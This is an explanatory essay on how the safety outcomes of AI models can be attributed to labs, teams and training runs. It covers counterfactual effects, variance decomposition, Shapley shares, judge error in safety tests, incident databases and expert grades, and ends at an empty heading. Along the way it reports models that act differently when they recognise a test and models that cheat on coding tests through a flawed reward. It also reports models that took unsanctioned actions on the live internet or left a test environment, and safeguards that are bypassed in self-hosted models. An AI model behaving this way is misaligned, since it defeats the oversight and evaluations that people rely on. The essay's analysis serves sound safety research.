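# Attributing the safety outcomes of AI systems to labs, teams and training runs

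## What it means to credit a lab, a team or a training run

The safety outcome of an AI model is either a measured behaviour that bears on harm, such as how often the model complies with harmful requests, or a harmful event in the world that involves the model. Attribution means tracing such an outcome to its causes. Credit and blame usually go to the lab, the organisation that trained and released the model, but the lab is only the broadest of several candidates. Within the lab, a training team made the decisions behind the model, including its data recipe, which is the choice of sources, filtering and mixing that defines what the model learns from. One training run, a single execution of training, turned that recipe into a model, and the result depended partly on chance. Someone then deployed the model, with or without further protections.

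Many of these candidates could explain a safety failure in Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set the model to write software exploits and to attack a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either. Perhaps Moonshot as a company gives refusing such requests a low priority. Perhaps the team in charge of the model's behaviour tried to teach it to refuse and did it badly, or the data recipe was heavy in exploit code, or a second run of the same recipe would have refused more often. Perhaps the model was ordinary and the service around it lacked a filter. The assessment's comparison with American models does not narrow this down, because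 the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, but these scores measure skill and do not show how readily a model refuses.

### How a model comes about, and who decides what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In simplified form:

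1. Developers and data workers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. Whoever picks the sources and the filters sets the data recipe.
2. In pretraining, the lab feeds this data to a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product is a base model with broad knowledge. Staff choose its size and its computing budget, while a random number, the seed, fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
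3. In post-training, the lab shapes how the base model behaves, with worked examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. The staff in charge decide what to reward, and alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Refusals of harmful requests come largely from this stage.
4. The lab, or another company that buys access, builds a product around the model, with an interface, tools and often a filter on what goes in and out. It decides who may use the product and monitors it after release.

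A lab can lose all control over the last stage. The Chinese lab Z.ai, for example, lets anyone download the weights of its model GLM-5.2. In its assessment of the model, CAISI (2026) noted that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out. A lab may also train its model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model (distillation), so the rival's decisions become part of the lab's own recipe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited. As a result, outsiders who suspect that a team or a recipe is responsible for an outcome often can't identify it.

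### Cause, tendency and responsibility

People who ask whether a lab is to blame may be asking what caused a particular failure, how much the lab's practices change failure rates in general, or who should answer for the harm. Evidence that helps settle one of these questions can be useless for another.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference between the first two with a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (which statisticians call an effect of a cause) and that it had done so in their own cases (a cause of an effect). The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, and open to argument at 80 mg. It held that the two women whose cases it examined closely could not establish the specific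 claim. Similarly, a study of fifty AI models could show that a training practice raises failure rates without showing whether it caused a fifty-first model to fail.

A lab can be held responsible for a model's failure even when nobody can say what fraction of the failure came from purchased data and what fraction from the lab's own rewards. The lab decided to release the model, and that decision was separate from everything that shaped the model in training. If the lab had tested the model and held it back, no user would have encountered the failure in that model.

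Compensation schemes already work similarly. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites a vaccine-injury fund in which roughly 60% of awards come from settlements, where the government never decides whether the vaccine caused the injury. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to manufacturers of defective components and software. A claimant must still show that the defect caused the damage, but not how the defect arose at the lab.

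*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that where several actors contribute to an outcome, assigning all responsibility to one of them becomes incoherent as legal doctrine. It proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the outcome. Of these, only contribution is a causal share. A lab that releases a model has considerable control and capacity to prevent harm, but its knowledge may be incomplete because suppliers keep information confidential and some risks appear only when components are combined. Waiting for exact causal shares can also leave nobody accountable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each member of a supply chain can plausibly blame the others. The case for holding the lab responsible for the decision to release seems strong, but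 it does not show that the lab's methods made the model worse than another lab's would have.

### The counterfactual effect

That last claim is causal, and it compares two histories. Write Y(1) for the outcome when a suspected cause is present and Y(0) for the outcome when it is absent and all else starts out the same. The effect of the cause on this one model is

Y(1) − Y(0).

If a model complies with 30% of harmful requests but would have complied with 10% had the lab left out one stage of post-training, that stage's effect is 20 percentage points. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a training stage's effect this way, with Y(0) as the outcome for the model that would have resulted if training had skipped that stage's updates and carried out all the others.

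A model either went through a training stage or it did not, so any figure for the stage's effect relies on an estimate of the outcome that didn't happen. A lab can retrain the model without the stage, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the start of treatment and withhold the drug. But developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and unless the lab controls the random choices in training, a single rerun mixes the stage's effect with ordinary variation between runs. The effect of a whole lab cannot be tested this way, because nobody can rerun events without the lab.

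Y(0) is also easy to leave vague. Dawid and Musio ask whether a patient's diabetes should be compared with what would have happened on no Lipitor, on 40 mg instead of 80, or after two years of use instead of three. These are different questions. "The effect of the lab" is vague in the same way, because the alternative might be an average lab, a particular rival with the same data and computing budget, or no model at all.

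Averages are easier. If many models resemble each other apart from one practice, the difference in their failure rates estimates the practice's average effect, and this in turn limits what one can say about a single case. Let p₁ be the failure rate with the practice and p₀ the rate without it. For a model that had the practice and failed, Dawid and Musio give bounds on the probability that it would not have failed otherwise:

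1 − p₀/p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁,

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. Suppose 30% of models fail with the practice and 10% without. The probability that the practice caused a given failure is then at least 67%, and may be 100%. If the rate without it is 20%, the lower bound drops to 33% and the upper one stays at 100%. More data of the same kind will not close that gap. So a practice that more than doubles the risk passes the civil courts' test of "more likely than not", while one that falls short of doubling it may still have been the probable cause.

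The bounds assume that the failed model resembles those in the data, and that a lab's choice of the practice is unrelated to how its models would have turned out anyway. The second assumption is hard to believe of AI labs, because a lab that takes a shortcut in its rewards may also be short of time for testing.

### Splitting the variation between labs, recipes and runs

A comparison of many models calls for a way to keep the levels apart. The usual one is a nested model, in which each level sits inside the one above:

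outcome = overall mean + lab + recipe within lab + run within recipe + measurement error.

Each term after the mean is a deviation. The lab term is how far the lab's models lie from the general average, the recipe term is how far one recipe lies from its lab's average, and so on down. The team has no term of its own: if every team uses one recipe, no data can tell the two apart. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and each one is a variance component. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share that lies between groups, here between labs:

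ICC = lab variance / (lab + recipe + run + error variance).

In an invented example, the average model fails a test 30% of the time, and the variances, in squared percentage points, are 20 for labs, 40 for recipes, 15 for runs and 25 for measurement error. The total is 100, so the ICC is 0.20. This is also the expected correlation between two models that one lab made with different recipes, so it measures how well a lab's record predicts its next model. If one of the lab's models fails 50% of the time, 20 points above average, the best linear guess for its next model with a new recipe is only 30 + 0.20 × 20 = 34%, because a single model is weak evidence about a lab. If five of the lab's models, each made with a different recipe, average 50%, the guess rises to about 41%.

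The ICC depends on the test as well as the labs. If a longer test cuts the error variance from 25 to 5, the ICC rises to 20/80 = 0.25, even though no lab has changed.

An analyst can model the lab term with fixed or random effects. With fixed effects, the analyst estimates a separate constant for each named lab, and the results apply only to those labs. With random effects, the analyst treats the labs as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much labs in that population vary, which is necessary for calculating the intraclass correlation (ICC).

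Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted fixed effects to 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They studied capability, but their method can also be applied to safety outcomes. In a regression that included computing power and release period, the developer accounted for about 14% of the variation across all models, and for up to 34% in narrower samples of major developers. Another 32% to 47% came from differences between individual models, which combine the effects of recipe, training run and measurement error. Some of the estimated lab effects were also very imprecise. OpenAI's was 0.81 (in log-odds) with a standard error of 0.69, too uncertain to distinguish it from the small developers used as the baseline.

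A share of variance describes a particular population and leaves out causes that do not vary within it. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, give the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. Human diets all contain it, so on Earth genes explain 100% of the variation in who falls ill. On an imagined planet where everyone has the mutation and diets differ, diet explains 100%. The disease has the same two causes on both planets. In the same way, if every lab bought the same contaminated dataset, the dataset could cause failures at all of them but explain none of the variance between them, because its effect would be hidden in the overall mean.

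### Two causes of one failure

Suppose a model cheats on its coding tasks only when two causes are both present. One is a flawed reward that counts any way of passing the tests as success, and the other is the reuse of an older model's outputs, which contain examples of cheating. Let Y(1) be the outcome with the flawed reward and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 means the model cheats and 0 means it doesn't. If the older outputs are reused in both cases, Y(1) − Y(0) = 1 − 0 = 1, so the flawed reward gets full blame. The same calculation gives the reused outputs full blame, so the total blame for one failure is 2.

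Causal contributions can correctly add up to more than 100%, and the total is misleading only if someone reads them as shares of a whole. Wensink and colleagues, following the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, point out that a lamp at home needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% causative, so the total is 500%.

To get slices, one can remove the causes in sequence. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, do this with risk factors for stroke, crediting each factor with the cases that its removal prevents after the earlier ones have gone. The sum is the same in every order, but the parts are not. In the coding example, whichever cause goes first gets 1, and the other gets 0 because no failure remains to prevent. Averaging over the two orders gives each cause one half. This average is the Shapley value.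 For n causes, with v(S) as the outcome when only the causes in the set S are present, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out.

Once v is known for every combination of causes, the rule fully determines each cause's share. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the conditions that only this formula meets: the shares add up to the whole; a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing; causes with interchangeable roles get equal shares; and when two games are combined, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. But the formula does not supply v. Five causes have 32 possible combinations, and only one of them actually happened, so somebody has to estimate v for the 31 counterfactuals.

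The conditions themselves are stipulations, since no experiment could show that blame must add up to one. The list of causes is also a choice. If we count the flawed reward as two necessary acts, one engineer's design and another's approval, each of the three causes gets a third of the blame, and the reward's total share rises from one half to two thirds with no change in what happened.

Other rules divide the same facts differently. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a "degree of responsibility" that he developed with Hana Chockler, which depends on how many other things would have to change before a given cause became decisive. A voter in a 6–5 election has degree 1. In an 11–0 election five other votes would have to switch first, and the degree falls to 1/6. The contrast with the Shapley value shows up when either the flawed reward or the reused outputs would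 have been enough alone:

| Rule | Both causes necessary | Either cause sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cause, keep the other | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley value is the same in both columns, but an engineer would want to know which one applies, because fixing the reward ends the problem in the first column and has no effect in the second until the reused outputs are also removed.

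An equal split need not be fair, either. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches a two-step procedure in American tort law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights come from outside the causal analysis, for instance from a judgement that the reward team had been warned and the data team had not. Some philosophers doubt that blame can always be divided. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which itself uses the Shapley value to split a group's blame, reports David Cooper's 1968 argument that a group can be to blame when no particular member is.

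## Measuring safety outcomes with tests, incident counts and grades

Analysts compare the safety of labs using tests of their models, counts of incidents, and expert grades. An incident is a single event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted against its developer's or user's intentions. All of this evidence contains error, which the nested model includes in its last term. Error unrelated to the lab makes comparisons less precise, but more data can reduce it. Error that differs from lab to lab is worse because it looks exactly like a lab effect in the data. A lab effect is the average difference associated with a lab after an analyst has held other stated factors constant.

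### What goes into a test score

Many safety tests now use three language models. An auditor model plays the user and probes the target, which is the model under test, over several turns. A judge model then reads the conversation and rates it. The score therefore depends on the auditor and the judge as well as the target.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how much. They built a tool, SimpleAudit, for users such as a Norwegian public agency that must choose between models when no suitable Norwegian safety test exists. The judge rates each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and the tool rescales the average to a score out of 100. The targets were three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each in its normal form and in a form without its trained refusals. Other Qwen3.5 models, always at least as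 large as the target, served as auditors and judges. The researchers ran eight scenarios on Norwegian safety and law, ten times for each combination of models. For each of the three roles they then calculated

partial η² = SS(role) / (SS(role) + SS(residual)),

where SS, the sum of squares, measures variation in the scores. SS(role) is the variation that goes with the choice of model for that role, and SS(residual) is what remains after all three roles.

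| Role | All six targets | Three normal targets only |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.518 | 0.859 |
| Auditor | 0.284 | 0.734 |
| Judge | 0.246 | 0.690 |

The target has the highest figure in both columns, and it also came first when the researchers analysed only the models without refusals. The figures for auditor and judge are still substantial, at 0.25 to 0.73 across the three analyses. The figures are not shares of a total, because each leaves out the variation due to the other two roles. A rough conversion into shares, which treats the roles as independent, gives the target about 38% of the variation among all six models, the auditor 14% and the judge 12%, with 36% unexplained. Among the three normal models, the target gets about 50%, and the auditor and judge together get 41%. The normal models are the better guide for comparing labs, because the public versions of leading models normally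 come with their refusals intact. Neither of the target's shares estimates a lab effect, because all the targets came from one lab.

A judge has much less influence on a comparison between two models than on a single score. If a judge marks every conversation 10 points too low, the gap between the two models stays the same. The auditor's influence does not cancel out in this way. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, it pushed all the normal models towards failure and the gaps between them collapsed. A weak auditor can also hide a gap, because it never presses hard enough to expose a failure. Two competent testers who use different auditors could therefore disagree about whether two labs differ at all.

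Judges also make errors that don't cancel out when labs are compared. The smallest judge in the study passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as serious failures. The two largest Qwen judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged the same conversations again. A judge that misses severe failures will favour a lab whose models fail rarely but badly over one whose models fail often but mildly.

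Scores also vary by chance. For the normal models, the score for a scenario in a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. Averaging nine runs reduced the distance to 0.9 points, but this overstates how stable the scores are, because the researchers drew the nine from the same ten runs. In a separate trial, they compared Borealis, a Norwegian-language model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes. Borealis did better by 0.8, 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points, from the smallest size to the largest. The 0.8-point difference was within the variation between reruns, and a buyer who tested only the smallest models could have concluded that the two performed equally well.

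### Why more questions do not cure judge error

Making a noisy test longer, the usual remedy, fails when the noise comes from the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Three judge models then scored the 141 usable answers under several wordings of the judge's instructions. About 94% of the answers were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the rest.

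The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. These three sources total 73%, and their combined share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge. Differences between answers within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. The wording of the instructions, apart from its interaction with the judge, contributed less than 0.5%.

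A simplified form of Messing's formula shows what a longer test can and cannot do. With N questions and M judges, the error variance of the average score is

σ²(question)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(question × judge)/(N × M).

The middle term does not depend on N. Suppose that scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, that judges differ in overall harshness with a standard deviation of 3, and that the last term is negligible. With 100 questions and one judge, the variance is 400/100 + 9 = 13, and the standard error is 3.6 points. With 10,000 questions and one judge, the standard error is still 3.0. With the original 100 questions and three judges, it is lower, at 2.6.

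Meanwhile the error that a careless tester would publish shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, because it accounts only for the choice of questions, and the interval narrows around one judge's opinion. Messing observed this in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Intervals from a single judge and a single wording should have contained the average over all judges and wordings 95% of the time, but at 2,000 comparisons they did so 78% of the time, less often than at 100. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination eight times would cost 120 times as much as using a single judge and wording, and gain only 5% more.

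MLCommons has since replaced its panel of judges with one evaluator model that always grades the same answer the same way. This makes AILuminate scores repeatable, but repeating a test can no longer reveal the evaluator's mistakes.

A comparison of labs also faces an error that neither study measured. A judge may be lenient towards one lab's answers in particular, and Gautam and colleagues list a preference for a judge's own output among the known biases of judge models. If the judge adds b₁ points to one lab's scores and b₂ to another's, the measured gap is

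(true score 1 − true score 2) + (b₁ − b₂).

A judge's bias cancels out of a comparison between labs if it is the same for every lab, but any difference becomes part of the apparent lab effect, however many questions the test has. Gautam and colleagues were unlikely to detect such favouritism because almost all their models came from one family, and Messing's calculation leaves out the interaction between the tested model and the judge. Using judges from several labs would help, provided the tester reports how each judge scored each lab's models.

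Labs can also exploit noise. Messing cites an earlier finding that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. If the scores of K equally good variants differ only by noise with standard deviation σ, the best score will on average exceed the true value by σ times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 2.0 for 27 variants, so if σ is 3 points, the lab gains an average of about 6 points over a rival that submits one equally good model.

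### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as in use, but models increasingly notice that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for unintended goals and behaviour, in 96% of cases. This figure measures how often the model suspected a test, and a model that suspects a test may still behave exactly as it would with a real user, in which case the suspicion does not distort the result.

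The trouble starts when behaviour changes and labs differ in how often their models notice. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises, f(test) its failure rate when it recognises a test, and f(real) its failure rate when it believes the situation is real. If recognition is unrelated to how hard the case is, the tester observes

a × f(test) + (1 − a) × f(real).

Suppose two labs have models that both fail 10% of the time in real use and 2% of the time when they recognise a test. If one lab's model recognises 90% of the test cases, its measured failure rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8%. If the other's recognises 40%, its measured rate is 6.8%. The first lab looks more than twice as safe, although the two models are equally safe in real use. Adding test cases would make the measured rates more precise but wouldn't remove the false difference. Tests can also make a model look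 less safe than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may go along with something it would refuse if it thought the situation was real.

Correcting for this requires both failure rates, but published results often give only some measure of *a*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But it gave little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the resulting change in the model's behaviour.

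These percentages aren't directly comparable. The 96% refers to cases where the model considered the possibility of a test, and the 43% to cases where internal signs of recognition were connected to a choice. A model's written output can differ from both. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in writing about being in a test. If testers ranked labs by how often this happens, a lab whose models write down their suspicions would look worse than one whose models don't disclose theirs.

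Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment tests designed so that models cannot reliably tell them from real deployment. These tests have to be checked on each lab's models, however, because one model may recognize a test that another does not.

### How incident databases name a developer

Incidents come from real use, so they avoid the artificiality of tests. The main public collection is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and from experts. It groups reports about the same event into one incident and names the system, its alleged developer, its deployer and the parties harmed. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify these records by cause, type of risk and severity. It now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How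 is AI harming us?*.

An earlier version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 14% of incidents since 2015 to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, the two highest shares. The stated base for these percentages was incidents whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported. That is puzzling, because the other eight developers would then need to average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta. Perhaps "unknown" counts as one of the ten. The developers behind almost half of all reported incidents are unknown, so the shares are weak evidence of who caused the most incidents overall.

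The half of cases with an unknown developer is probably not a random sample. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most common purpose of the systems in the database is making deepfake videos. A viewer can tell that a video is fake without knowing whose model made it, whereas a lawyer who files invented court cases usually has to explain where they came from. Counts by developer will therefore tend to overstate the share of incidents involving labs with famous chatbots and to miss labs whose models people download and run under other names.

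Incidents can be hard to count by developer even when the developer is named. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* entry combines incidents in which OpenAI was both developer and deployer, those in which it was only the developer, and those that harmed it. Counting every incident in the entry would therefore blame OpenAI for some in which the database lists it as a victim. One incident, about a Russian network that seeded chatbots with propaganda, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as developers, so it adds one to each company's count. Elsewhere the database treats ChatGPT as an organisation and lists it as the deployer of a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar.

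The car dealer's case also shows why the roles matter. A lab trained the underlying model, but the dealer chose to put a chatbot in front of customers and could have limited what it was able to promise. In other cases a user sets out to do harm, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused. The lab's contribution to those incidents is usually that its safeguards failed to stop someone. Comparing labs fairly therefore requires knowing how often people tried, since a lab that attracts more fraudsters can have more incidents even with better safeguards.

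Comparisons between labs also depend on whether we count incidents or actions. In July 2026, models from two labs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. According to the AI Incident Database's *open source maintainers* entry, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which leaves two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The database records a single incident, so counting incidents gives each lab one. With either count, we would still need the number of test runs each model had to compare how likely they were to misbehave.

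Incidents could be weighted by severity, so that a death counts for more than an embarrassing reply, but the result would again depend on who judges. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which by convention counts as "fair". Several language models matched the experts' later consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a small sample.

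### From incidents to rates

What a comparison needs is a rate, and a public count is some way from one. The expected number of recorded incidents for a lab is

incident rate × exposure × probability of a report.

Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of conversations or the hours that agents worked. The database gives only the product of the three quantities, so to recover the rate, an analyst has to find the other two elsewhere or assume that they are the same for every lab.

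Incident counts depend on how much people use a system as well as on how safe it is. Incidents associated with OpenAI rose steeply in 2023, after ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and the simplest explanation is that far more people were using an OpenAI product. Incidents across the whole database have also risen. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index 2026, gives fewer than 100 a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. If use grew faster than safety improved, these totals would rise even if every model became safer.

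The chance that an incident is reported depends on who is paying attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five per incident, but the reports are unevenly spread. Incidents in the OpenAI entry have between one and 58 reports each. The incident with 58 concerns a lawyer who presented court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Another, with 46, concerns allegations that ChatGPT helped a man plan a shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI denies responsibility. Counting incidents instead of reports removes some of this imbalance, but it still misses incidents that nobody reported, and a small failure at a famous company is more likely to interest a journalist than the same failure at an obscure one.

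Reporting is also voluntary. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come mostly from civil society, and that such databases lack industry support and much of the information needed to learn from a failure. As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim also describe a conflict between learning and accountability, because companies report less when a report can bring a penalty. A low place in a league table of labs is a kind of penalty. OpenAI added an incident to its own entry when it disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whereas a lab that monitors its systems poorly would have had nothing to disclose.

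### Six incidents against three

Suppose that none of these problems exists, and that two labs with equal use have six incidents and three. Twice as many sounds like a real difference. If both labs had the same underlying rate, each of the nine incidents would be equally likely to fall to either lab, like the toss of a coin. The probability of six or more heads in nine tosses is

(84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 512 = 130/512 ≈ 0.25.

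A split at least this uneven in either direction is twice as likely, so two labs with identical rates would produce one about half the time (two-sided p-value of about 0.51). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first lab's rate to the second's runs from 0.43 to about 12, so the first lab's rate could be less than half the second's or about twelve times as high. An analyst would need roughly 70 incidents between the two labs to have an 80% chance of detecting that one lab's true rate is double the other's.

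If the first lab's systems are used twice as much as the second lab's, both labs have a rate of 3 incidents per unit of use (6/2 and 3/1). If they are used four times as much, the first lab's rate is half the second's. The ranking of the labs therefore depends on how much their systems are used, which the incident database does not record.

When exposure is known but counts are small, statisticians pull each lab's rate towards the average of all labs, a method called shrinkage. For counts, a common form is

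estimated rate = w × (incidents / exposure) + (1 − w) × average rate,

with w = exposure / (exposure + k) and k = average rate / variance of the true rates between labs. The more a lab's models are in use, the more weight its own record gets. If labs truly differ a great deal, k is small and the estimates move little. Suppose that in the example the average rate is 4.5 incidents per unit of use, the variance between labs is also 4.5, and each lab has one unit of use. Then k = 1 and w = ½, and the estimates are 5.25 and 3.75. The first lab still looks worse, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. The formula needs a figure for how much labs differ, and a handful of labs can't supply a good one.

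*League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examined rankings of schools by exam results and hospitals by patient outcomes. Raw results partly reflect an institution's intake, so a fair comparison must adjust for pupils' earlier attainment or patients' condition on arrival. Even after adjustment, each institution's rank is usually so uncertain that the data cannot separate most of them. At best, such rankings can identify a few extreme cases for closer examination. An AI lab's equivalent of intake is its mix of users and tasks, and incident databases hold little information on either. There are also far fewer labs than schools, and each lab has far fewer recorded failures than a school has exam results.

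Investigators with access to the labs can learn of incidents that harmed nobody outside the company and that no journalist heard about, and they can apply one definition of an incident everywhere. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, covered 44 incidents across several labs in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. That is still a small number for ranking labs. If the incidents were spread evenly over four labs, any two labs would have 22 between them, well short of the 70 or so needed to detect a doubling. Investigators also still depend on each lab's own monitoring, since a lab cannot hand over records of events it failed to notice. Such a collection is better evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, and of how they happen, than of which lab has the most.

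### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank concerned with risks from advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. Its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, released in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven researchers and governance specialists based the grades on public documents and on information from the companies. The indicators fall under risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. Most of these concern what a company does, plans or discloses, so a company can do well on them without evidence that its models fail less often.

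Anthropic came first with a C+, followed in order by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, a French company new to the index. No company received an A in any category, and all nine failed on existential safety, which concerns the danger that AI more capable than people escapes human control. Meta had risen two places since the previous edition half a year earlier, and xAI had fallen three. These shifts may reflect real changes in the companies, or they may only show that small differences decide the order.

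Mistral objected that the institute had designed its framework for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, according to AFP's French report on Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral releases many open-weight models, which others can download and modify. The businesses that adopt them decide how to tune and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their setting requires. By this argument, the index marks Mistral down for not doing work that belongs to its customers. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most of the companies, had not answered the questionnaire. He said he had expected more from a European company. Mistral said it complies with the EU's AI Act.

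The reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company can be right about a questionnaire's design even if it ignored the questionnaire. The results partly fit Mistral's complaint, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models and all finished in the bottom five. But they would also have finished there if open-weight developers do less about safety. Mistral has a stronger case on the division of responsibility than on the risk. Anyone who hosts a downloaded model can get round its safeguards, as the case of GLM-5.2 showed, and one customer's controls don't bind the next person who downloads it.

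Not answering the survey may have affected the grades as much as releasing open weights. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer either, and together with Mistral they hold the last four places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of the four non-responders taking exactly those places would be 1 in 126. Z.ai, the only one of the four open-weight developers that answered, ranked above all of them. Companies that neglect safety may be less inclined to fill in forms about it, or the panel may have had less evidence to give them credit for. Having seven reviewers does not help to distinguish these explanations. Averaging their grades reduces the effect of individual quirks, but all seven can make the same mistake if they lack the same document.

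A single letter grade also combines very different things. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that Anthropic led in five of the six categories while the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". Krishan discusses the grade alongside press reports that link the company's technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. Even if the reports are right, one event cannot show whether well-graded companies cause less harm overall.

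In their remarks to AFP, neither Mistral nor Tegmark cited any evidence that companies with better grades have safer models. A direct test would compare the grades from one edition with failure rates that independent testers measured afterwards. The test would be weak with only nine companies, because the correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Incident counts would be a poor substitute for the failure rates. OpenAI is second in the index and has the highest share of incidents in the MIT tracker, which could mean that better grades don't go with less harm, or only that so many people use ChatGPT.

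## How much depends on the particular training run

Estimating the run term in the nested model requires training several models with the same recipe. Outsiders can't do this with a leading lab's models, and when a lab releases only one model per recipe, the public sees the result of only one run. Researchers have repeated runs with small open models, and the size of the run's effect depends on whether they measure which harmful requests succeed or how many do.

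### How identical runs drift apart

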